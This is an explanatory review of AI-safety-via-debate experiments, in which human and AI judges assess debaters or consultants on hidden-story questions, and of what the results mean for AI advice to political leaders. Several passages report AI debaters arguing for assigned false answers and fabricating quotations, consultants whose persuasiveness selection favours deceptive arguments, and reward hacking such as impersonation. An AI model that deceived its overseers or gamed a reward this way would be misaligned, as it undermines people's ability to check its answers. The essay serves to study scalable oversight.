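# Human-judge debate experiments and their relevance to policy advice

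## What a debate experiment measures

A debate experiment tests whether a person, called the judge, can find the right answer to a question after hearing two better-informed debaters argue for opposite answers. The debaters may be people or AI systems. The researchers already know the right answer and count how often the judge picks it. AI safety researchers proposed such tests in 2018 because they expected AI systems to give more and more advice that the people receiving it could not check.

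Political leaders now receive advice of that kind. According to press reports, President Donald Trump spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, and asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly replied that Maduro was a deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). US forces captured Maduro a few weeks later. The source cited for the reply is a partisan letter, based on press accounts, that told Trump to preserve the records. According to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), there is no evidence that the chatbot determined the operation.

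Whatever part the reply played, it was a forecast about the mood of a foreign population, and probably no one in the room could have checked it. A leader can ask the chatbot for its reasons, but those come from the same system as the forecast. Suppose a second AI system has the job of attacking the forecast. If the first left out the armed groups that would lose by Maduro's fall, the second can win the argument by raising them, and the leader hears about them without having known to ask.

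### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a zero-sum game. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The researchers, then at the AI company OpenAI, meant the game as a training method. A system would repeatedly debate a copy of itself, with a reward for each win, and would learn to give answers that hold up against an opponent's objections. After training, it could answer questions without a debate.

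Debate experiments address a problem now called scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs.

Debate works as a form of oversight only if, in the words of the 2018 paper, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Where that holds, a debater does best by telling the truth, because a capable opponent will expose anything else. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could be true in some settings and false in others.

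"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Bob's first statement would have chosen Bali without remembering the passport, and one who stopped a statement later would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate therefore continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow one line of argument to a point the judge can settle, without listing every consideration, such as the beaches or the February weather. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two strong players finish the game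 and count the score.

The paper also gives a mathematical result in which a computer program replaces the human judge. The program must finish in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one adviser gives this judge an answer and a proof, the judge can settle the problems in a class called NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, much as a completed sudoku is easy to check even if it was hard to solve. If two debaters with unlimited computing power argue before the same judge for a polynomial number of turns, and both play perfectly, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

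Counting prime numbers shows where the extra power comes from. Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion. The judge has no time to test a trillion numbers, so Alice must also state how many of those primes lie in the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one half-count is false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and after about forty splits a single number is left, which the judge checks. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob never has a false half to point to.

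Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". Real debaters have limited computing power, which mattered a good deal in the physics debates of 2019 and 2020, and real judges have their own opinions. The first worry the paper lists is that people may believe whatever they want to hear.

Training by debate has since had some success with AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task well. When one model argued alone before a deliberately weakened judge, it learned tricks such as impersonation and announcing that the judge was convinced. When there was an opponent and a chance to reply, accuracy with the weakened judge was nearly the same as with a standard judge who heard one argument and one rebuttal. Most experiments with human judges set training aside and test whether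 the person ends up with the right answer.

### The parts of an experiment

Each trial starts with a question and two candidate answers, one right and one wrong. The researchers know which is right. Two debaters argue, usually for a fixed number of rounds and under a word limit, and the judge picks an answer. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer.

In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, but experimenters usually assign the answers. Irving and colleagues recommended this for human debaters in particular, because two people free to choose might both be inclined to tell the truth, leaving the experiment without a liar. When answers are assigned, judge accuracy is also the share of debates that the honest side wins, and a judge who guesses at random scores 50%.

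A judge's accuracy of, say, 80% means little unless we know what the judge would have scored without the debate. The simplest comparison is direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and the two answers but no arguments. It identifies questions that the judge could have got right from general knowledge or from the wording.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at New York University introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single adviser, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time, and the judge may ask questions. The design imitates the worst case of a common way of training chatbots, in which a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. In that worst case, raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, so the model learns to sound right. Assigning the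 correct answer half the time also means that the judge starts with each answer equally likely to be correct, as in a debate.

Because the consultant is wrong half of the time, the score is an average of two numbers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compute it by running each consultant on both the right and the wrong answer. Write *r* for how often the judge accepts a consultant who is right, and *w* for how often the judge accepts one who is wrong. Then

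accuracy = (*r* + (1 − *w*)) / 2

A judge who accepts a right consultant 90% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time judges 90% of the first group and 40% of the second correctly, for a score of (90 + 40) / 2 = 65%. A more suspicious judge, who accepts right consultants 60% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, also scores 65%. The score depends only on the difference between the two acceptance rates, *r* and *w*. If a judge always believes the consultant, *r* and *w* are equal and the score is 50%, regardless of the consultant's skill.

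The formula limits how accurate a credulous judge can be. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael remarked that the AI judge used by Khan and colleagues believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge can score at most 60%, and only by accepting every right consultant and 80% of the wrong ones. The AI judge scored 54%. So when debate beats consultancy by a wide margin, part of the margin may come from the judge's trust in a lone adviser to whom the experimenters assign the wrong answer half the time.

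Open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would itself give, is closer to the way people use a chatbot. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested it at Google DeepMind with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their consultant chose correctly on 88% of questions about an article that the judge could not see. A judge who always agreed would score 88%. The judge described above, who accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, would score about 84% (0.88 × 90 plus 0.12 × 40), even though only this judge ever catches a mistake. The same debate result can therefore look impressive against consultancy and poor against open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant is assigned the right and wrong answers equally often.

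### Creating a gap between judge and debaters

A useful test question is one that the judge cannot answer alone but someone else can. If the judge already knows the answer, the debate adds nothing, and if nobody knows it, researchers cannot tell whether the judge found the truth or was misled by a persuasive speaker. Researchers worry most about AI systems that know more than any person, a situation in which there would be no answer key. They therefore study a scaled-down version, in which a non-expert judge represents humanity and someone else, or the source text, supplies the correct answers. This method requires questions with one clearly right answer, which many policy questions lack.

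Experimenters can create a gap between debaters and judge by letting only the debaters read a key document, which is called information asymmetry. Irving and colleagues suggested this when AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so that the debaters' advantage would come from knowing more rather than thinking better. Their own trial used images of handwritten digits, with a simple image classifier as the judge. Two programs each claimed a digit and took turns revealing single pixels. From six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the two sides chose the six pixels and the lying side had to commit to its false digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the games. This is some evidence that honesty can have an advantage, although neither side could lie about a pixel in this game.

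Later experiments with hidden stories kept that feature. The debaters could quote short passages, and the software marked genuine quotations for the judge. Khan and colleagues think their results depend on this. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Irving and colleagues had likewise pointed out that debating the result of a coin toss is useless if the coin stays covered.

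The other way to create a gap between judge and debaters is unequal ability. Both see the same material, but the debaters are better at the subject. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debated before members of the public on scientific and technological developments that few non-specialists know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). This is closer to the position of a leader with an AI adviser, but the gap is harder to measure. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" When only the debaters have read a story, the answer is clearly the story's contents. For a question about economic sanctions, it might be facts, reasoning, or merely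 fluency.

The result depends on the kind of gap between judge and debaters. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat direct answering when the article was hidden from the judge, for all but their weakest AI judge. On tasks with nothing hidden, debate gave suitably weak judges a small advantage or none. A judge answering directly without the article has very little information, so almost any honest information will help. A large gain in that setting therefore doesn't imply a large gain when judge and debaters start from the same facts.

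### Why so many judges are AI systems

Human judges are slow and expensive. Michael and colleagues needed from February to August 2023 to collect 413 sessions from 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges. No one could judge two questions about the same story, because the first debate would have given away parts of it. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges, trained them, kept 21, and used over a thousand hours of paid judging time. Kenton and colleagues used language models in place of people and made about five million model calls across nine sets of questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses AI judges, to test whether debate produces better reward signals for training. An AI judge suits that purpose because it may well do the judging in the real training run too.

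An AI judge is a stand-in for a human leader receiving advice, and there are signs that it is a poor one. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, people were more accurate than AI judges in every condition. Carro and colleagues compared 507 human decisions with more than 75,000 by AI judges and found that debate raised people's accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly, so debate had fewer errors to correct than it did with people, whose accuracy began below 50%.

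## Human debaters and reading-comprehension questions

In 2022 and 2023, researchers at New York University published three debate experiments with human debaters and judges, all using questions about long stories. In the first two, reading arguments did not make judges more accurate. In the third, by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues presented this as the first evidence that debate helps people find the truth on a realistic task. The experiments differ in what the judge could see and what the researchers compared debate with, and both differences help explain the results.

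### The QuALITY questions

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which was designed to test whether language models could understand long texts. Most are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and they run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Hired writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four possible answers.

Two groups of readers then tested every question. One group read the whole text with no time limit, and the researchers kept a question only if most of these readers agreed on the answer and found the question unambiguous. The other group had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. A question counted as hard if most of these hurried readers got it wrong. Of the 6,737 questions, 3,360 were hard. When new readers took their time and voted in groups of three, they matched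 the official answer on 89.1% of the hard questions.

These questions suit debate research because people can usually answer them after reading the story but usually can't after only glancing at it. In one example, readers must identify what showed the humility of a space pilot called Si Pond. The right answer is that he didn't expect anyone at a glamorous bar to treat him as a celebrity. A tempting wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. A keyword search will find both scenes, but it takes more reading to learn that he would have preferred a more useful reward than the watch. For a debate, the experimenters keep only the right answer and one tempting wrong answer of the four options.

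### Two studies in which arguments did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents each time for a wrong one, because wrong answers were harder to defend.

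The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds with the full story, then 30 seconds to answer after it disappeared. In one condition they saw only the story. In another they also saw the excerpts the writers had picked for each answer, and in a third they saw the arguments as well.

Excerpts made judges more accurate, but adding arguments to the excerpts did not improve accuracy further. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts added, and 71.7% with both excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

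In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, those who said they read the excerpts had been more accurate than those who didn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Twenty-one of the 91 had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading. More time would probably not have changed the result, because pilot tests with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same accuracy. Parrish and colleagues suspected instead that the cause was the writers working independently, which meant nobody had pointed out what was wrong with a misleading argument.

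Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, in which they paid new writers to attack the existing arguments. They also chose their judges more carefully, recruiting 32 freelancers and keeping the 16 who did best in a pilot. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could again consult the story. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, using a slider whose middle position meant "no answer".

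Judges who had the counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. Judges who had only the story and the excerpts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that it paid to abstain unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Judges were now right 64.7% of the time with arguments and 66.7% without, and wrong about 13% of the time either way. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. With only 16 judges, the study could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

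The researchers reread the arguments for four stories, gave them average ratings above 7 out of 10, and found that 85% to 90% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they were attacking. The counter-arguments were therefore not obviously bad, and some of the questions may have been the problem. When a question had a plain factual answer, the writer defending the wrong answer was at a strong disadvantage. Other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were defensible to some extent. Parrish and colleagues thought these interpretive questions made the task especially hard for debate. They concluded that debate may not help with reading comprehension, though it might still help with highly technical tasks.

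### One session from the 2023 experiment

Michael and colleagues removed the judge's access to the story and let the judge question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. They used only hard questions about Gutenberg stories. Every unhurried reader had answered these questions correctly, and answering them took more than a sentence or two of context.

In one session, the judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story *The Cool War*, sold small arms to the Cubans. Debater A argued for the right answer, that Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans. Debater B argued that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge started by giving each answer a 50% probability.

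Each debater then wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. A statement could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation, which the software highlighted in yellow. Anything not highlighted could be false, and even a verified quotation could mislead if the debater left out the surrounding text.

Debater A quoted a report about two arrested Cuban agents who blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side welcomed any disturbance near the United States. The judge moved to 70% for B, partly because of a misreading that the judge later admitted. The judge then asked A to show that the "fat little Russian" was Pashkov and asked B for the whole conversation about the arms sale.

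In the next round A quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat. B quoted other lines from the sale but not the conversation the judge wanted. The judge moved to 60% for A and asked for the conversation again. A quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. B finally quoted part of the conversation, but it helped A because it showed Pashkov slipping that invoice into his pocket. The judge moved to 99% for A and ended the debate.

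Michael and colleagues chose this example because it shows debate at its best. When a lone consultant argued for B's answer to the same question, the judge did not reach the right answer.

The judge's score is

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability that the judge gives to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. In the session above, the judge asked for two more rounds after the openings, so the score is log₂(0.99) − 0.10, or about −0.11. The best possible score is zero. Had the judge stopped after the openings, with 30% on the right answer, the score would have been log₂(0.3), or −1.74. Someone who says 50% and leaves at once scores −1, and someone who ends with 99% on the wrong answer scores −6.64 before any penalty for length.

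The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so judges do best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honest reporting in this way a proper scoring rule. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of an answer, and such answers are correct 70% of the time. Reporting 70% gives an average score of −0.88, while reporting 99% gives −2.00. The judges were paid by the hour, so the score affected only their place on a leaderboard.

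The penalty of 0.05 keeps debates short. A judge who is 90% sure gains from another round if it will raise that confidence to about 92%. Bowman (2023) pointed out in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that the test would stop working without some limit. The debaters quote a little more of the story in each round, so the judge could eventually read the story and ignore them.

### Debate against consultancy

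The 413 sessions fell into four groups because the researchers used both humans and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, as debaters and consultants. The judges were always human. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as a single debater, so that judges could see the same amount of text in both formats.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score | Calibration error |
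|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Consultancy, human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| Debate, GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| Consultancy, GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

With human debaters, judges answered correctly 10 percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). Because there were so few sessions, the data are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points.

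Judges did better in debates than in consultancies, even though debates were 68% as long and showed them less of the story (3.5% on average, against 5.8%). When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges believed the consultant 40% of the time. Since their overall accuracy in consultancies was 74%, they must have believed honest consultants a little under 90% of the time. Some judges said afterwards that they could never be sure whether a consultant was hiding something.

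The calibration error in the table is the average gap between how sure judges said they were and how often they were right. It was smallest in human debates, but even there, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. These overconfident mistakes explain why the average score in human debates, −0.89, is barely better than the −1 that a judge could get by saying 50% at the start. In the other three formats, judges would have scored better on average by saying 50% at the start.

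Bowman, a co-author of all three experiments, said that judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions, even after the students had practiced for several hours a week over several months. Bowman saw no easy way to lower that rate.

When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It gave less than half as much new quotation per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was material it had already used. It was also a poor liar, so judges had little need of an opponent to expose its lies. They were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. They learned to ask it for a summary of the whole story, which sometimes gave away the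 truth.

### Why the third experiment succeeded

Michael and colleagues offer several reasons why their result differs from the earlier ones. Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater who lied always risked having to defend the lie in another round. Their judges could also ask questions. These judges had to rely on the debaters, whereas the 2022 judges could skim the story themselves and may have learned more from that than from the arguments.

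Experiments with AI judges give some reason to doubt that the extra rounds were decisive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also used QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. Their "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither side has seen the other's case, closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which used programming and logic problems, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and in preliminary tests neither did letting the judge ask questions. People may get more out of a rebuttal than these models did, since the judge of *The Cool War* changed sides only after asking for more evidence.

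Hiding the story from the judge is a more convincing explanation. It fits the single-turn study, where excerpts from the story helped people and arguments about it did not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly concludes from the QuALITY experiments as a group that some of the gain probably comes from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check an answer.

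In consultancy, unlike in debate, the judge saw no evidence chosen by someone on the other side. A consultant defending the wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, whereas an opponent will look for that passage and quote it. Hiding the story cannot by itself explain why debate beat consultancy, because the story was hidden in both. The amount of evidence cannot explain it either, because consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did.

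Setting the three results side by side, as Carro and colleagues do in their summary of the field, can hide a difference in what the experiments tested. In 2022, the judges who saw no arguments still saw excerpts chosen by both sides, so those studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has evidence from both sides. They found that arguments don't help. The 2023 experiment found that hearing two sides is better than hearing one, which is compatible with the 2022 result. It had no group of judges who saw both debaters' quotations without their arguments, so nobody knows how close to 84% such judges would have come.

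If most of the benefit of debate comes from evidence that one side would rather leave out, an adviser's opponent is useful to a leader mainly for finding documents and facts, and the leader needs some way to confirm that they are genuine. In these experiments, the yellow highlighting provided that confirmation without error.

### Whether stronger debaters would help

Michael and colleagues argue that as debaters become more skilled, debate should work better and consultancy worse. They base this partly on a comparison between GPT-4 and human debaters, in which judge accuracy rose from 78% with GPT-4 to 84% with humans in debates, and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. But neither change is statistically significant on its own, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill. For example, GPT-4's training to be honest and helpful may have made it unusually bad at defending wrong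 answers.

The rest of the argument comes from the sessions that judges got wrong. The researchers read all of these and labelled what had happened, often with more than one label per session. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The researchers reasoned that a more skilled honest debater would find the missing evidence, while a more skilled dishonest consultant would hide evidence better.

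These percentages are based on small numbers, about 11 of 24 debates and 13 of 25 consultancies. Looking only at failures is also a problem, because the honest side lost every debate that the judge got wrong, so those debates are likely to contain mistakes by the honest debater. Debates that the judge got right may contain just as many mistakes by the dishonest debater, but nobody counted those. If both debaters improve, the honest one will miss less evidence and the dishonest one will make fewer blunders, and we can't tell from the error analysis which effect is larger. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their high accuracy may be partly due to dishonest debaters who failed to find the best strategy or gave up too soon.

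Many of the errors were unrelated to the debaters' skill. In 38% of the failed debates, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29% the dishonest debater exploited one of the judge's mistaken intuitions. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could reply to the other. The researchers suggest an easy way to prevent this last mistake, which is to require one more round after the openings and after any change of mind. Better debaters might not help an inattentive judge, and they might be better at exploiting the judge's intuitions.

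A direct test has to make both debaters stronger and measure how the judge's accuracy changes. Arnesen and colleagues did this by training a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates against copies of itself. For the judge, they trained GPT-4 Turbo on human judgments, many of them from the 2023 experiment. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, even though it rewarded them for winning regardless of which answer was right. Training a consultant to be more persuasive brought no such improvement.

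So the inference has some support, and experiments with AI debaters chosen for their persuasiveness, again on QuALITY, add to it. But the support is limited to debates about hidden stories with verified quotations, where the decisive evidence is usually somewhere in the text and greater skill consists largely in finding it. The argument is weaker when the dispute is about how to interpret evidence that everyone already has, as with the questions about mood that caused problems in the two-turn study. Michael and colleagues also mention knowledge that a debater can't back up with a short quotation, such as an expert's intuition built up from many cases.

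### The people and the stories

The 19 participants in the 2023 experiment were unusual judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, and six were members of the research team, who knew what the experiment was meant to test. The other was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Since they debated as well as judged, they knew from experience how a dishonest debater might try to fool them. They also learned the right answer after every session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong.

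Even in this group, judges differed a lot. The better half were right in at least 90% of human debates, and the two best made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them. The 84% average therefore depends on who was judging, and there is no obvious way to use it to predict how well a busy official with no training would do.

The researchers also changed the experiment while it was running. They developed consultancy only in June 2023 and added GPT-4 in July, while participants joined and left. It is unclear which format this favoured, because judges had more general experience by the time they took part in consultancies but were new to that format after months of judging debates. The gap between human debate and human consultancy remained just significant (p = 0.0487) when the researchers adjusted for differences between individual judges. That adjustment does not account for what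 each judge learned over time, and a repeat of the experiment could easily give a p-value above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The use of fiction may be the design choice that matters most for policy advice. Judges had no reason to favour either answer about a story they had never read, and in 91% of debates their opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues say that they did not test debate on judges with strong existing views, and that results might differ for political or ideological questions. Later experiments have used judges with prior beliefs.

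Fiction also gave the judges an unusually clear task, which was to pick the answer that the question's author had marked as correct. After the sessions, debaters rated about 10% of the questions as equally arguable either way, but even for those the judge could consider what the question's author probably had in mind. Michael and colleagues note that when people bring their own questions to an AI system, any ambiguity has to be resolved according to the asker's situation, values and goals. The debaters would need to know or learn these, and they might try to persuade the judge to accept an interpretation of the question that favors their side.

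## AI debaters chosen for their persuasiveness

To test whether better debaters lead to better judgments, researchers need to vary the debaters' skill, which is hard with people but fairly easy with language models. Khan and colleagues had AI systems argue the same kind of QuALITY question that the New York University students had argued, and compared more persuasive debaters with less persuasive ones. Human judges who couldn't see the story picked the right answer 88% of the time after reading debates between the most persuasive AI systems, 78% of the time with a single consultant, and 60% of the time with no help.

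### The test with human judges

Both debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo with access to the full story. They argued for three rounds, writing at the same time in each, so neither could answer the other before the second round. A debater had 150 words per round and a consultant had 300, which kept the transcripts equally long. A quotation counted as verified only if its words matched the story exactly, apart from punctuation and capital letters.

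The researchers picked their 21 judges for how well they explained their decisions and how often they agreed with one another. They did not select for accuracy, because real overseers would have no answer key to measure it against. In the final test, the judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions without feedback.

| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judge (GPT-4 Turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
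| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In some sessions the judge read a finished transcript, and in others the judge could ask questions after each round. Debate beat consultancy in both formats (p = 0.001 without questions and p = 0.048 with them). Asking questions made no difference to accuracy in debates, which surprised the researchers, since a judge can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Michael and colleagues had named such questions as one likely reason for their own positive result.

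Debate and consultancy were tested on the same 47 questions, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the comparison with unaided judges. The 60% for unaided judges comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain over them is only a rough estimate.

The judges were, if anything, too cautious in debates, whereas the 2023 judges had been overconfident. In debates, the judges were at least 75% sure of their answers to 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. Several judges answered each question, and combining their answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The researchers could not tell whether pooling cancelled out the judges' mistakes or the debaters', but an adviser's office could still copy this method by having several people judge the same question separately.

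### How to make a debater more persuasive

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling instead of training their debaters. The debater wrote N versions of each argument (16 in the human test), and a second model estimated how likely each version was to win. Like the judge, the second model had no access to the story. It was given each version alongside a dummy reply: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The debater then used the version with the highest estimate.

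One debate was about how a narrator regards a man who claims to be an alien. A draft that quoted the narrator's blunt dismissals got an estimate of 99.98%. Another draft for the same answer, which quoted the narrator's remark about appreciating the man's cleverness, got 95%. That remark may have helped the other side a little.

This procedure does not use the answer key. It selects whatever is likely to win, whether the answer being defended is right or wrong, so it offers an easy way to preview what training a model to win debates might do.

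The researchers measured persuasiveness by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice and swapped sides in between. Twenty debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection, played a tournament before an AI judge. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the expected result depends only on the difference between two ratings:

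win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Averaged over several AI judges, GPT-4 Turbo with sixteen drafts had a rating of 141. Claude 2.1, from the AI company Anthropic, had 79 with four drafts, and the older GPT-3.5 had −60 with sixteen. By the rating formula, GPT-4 Turbo should beat GPT-3.5 in about 76% of debates.

### Why persuasion helped in debates and hurt in consultancies

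Greater skill helps both sides, so when two copies of a model debate, the judge becomes more accurate only if the honest copy gains more from it. To check this, Khan and colleagues gave each model two ratings, one for debates in which it had the right answer and one for debates in which it had the wrong one. The first was higher, and the gap widened as models became more persuasive overall. With no gap, the judge would be right half the time regardless of the debaters' skill. With a gap of 200 points, the honest copy wins 76% of the time, which is about what the AI judge achieved with the best debaters.

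The researchers then had copies of each model debate new questions. The higher a model's rating in the tournament, the more accurate the AI judge was.

The debaters' use of quotations may explain why the honest side gained more. Stronger debaters used longer quotations and more verified ones, while weaker debaters were more likely to make quotations up. Searching harder helps the honest side more, because a story usually contains passages that support the right answer. Similarly, after Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to win debates, it quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. A consultant that they trained to persuade a judge without an opponent quoted less, and nearly everything it quoted in its second speech repeated the first. An AI judge not used in training ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge did (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants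 the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned tricks that worked on the original judge in particular.

Khan and colleagues found the opposite trend in consultancy, where more persuasive consultants made the AI judge less accurate because selection improved their arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones. The researchers suspect that models trained to be honest and helpful already argue well for the truth, so choosing among many drafts mostly increases their chance of finding deceptive approaches.

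Part of this decline is arithmetic, since a judge who accepts nearly every consultant's answer cannot score much above 50%. Debate has no such ceiling, because the judge must always reject one of the two debaters.

The decline therefore depends on a judge who trusts consultants more as they become more fluent. Before Arnesen and colleagues trained their AI judge on human decisions, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time. Afterwards it agreed with even the most persuasive consultant only about half the time, and its accuracy did not fall as the consultants improved. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. A chatbot's growing fluency is a danger to that person mainly if it leads the person to trust it more.

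### Which of these trends hold for people

The trends in the last few paragraphs come from AI judges. In their main test, Khan and colleagues showed people only one kind of debater, GPT-4 Turbo with sixteen drafts, so it cannot show whether people judge better as debaters become more persuasive.

In one smaller check, human judges made 519 judgments about debates and consultancies by Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. The judges were less accurate in these debates than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, and they found the weaker consultants much less persuasive. This agrees with the results from AI judges.

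Two details weaken the human evidence. People were almost equally accurate when judging debates by Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, even though the two models' ratings were 139 points apart, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers concluded that different things persuade people and AI judges. Also, people judging finished transcripts were 86% to 92% accurate in all the experiments with GPT-4 models, although the first of these experiments used no selection and the last used sixteen drafts. The questions and prompts also changed between experiments, so the results don't isolate the effect of selection. Still, the human data show a benefit from using a better model and no clear benefit from picking its most persuasive drafts.

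"Persuasive" here means only that a debater wins debates about a story under a word limit, with software checking every quotation. People may not cope as well with debaters who set out to manipulate them, or with persuasion on political issues, where they bring their own opinions.

### When the judge can see everything

In the experiments described so far, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. Khan and colleagues also tried debates with AI judges in which nothing was hidden from the judge, and these mostly failed. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard sets of questions, it did worse than a model answering alone on all of them except TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did not benefit from GPT-4's arguments either. On very hard science questions, the debaters did not know enough to build a convincing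 case.

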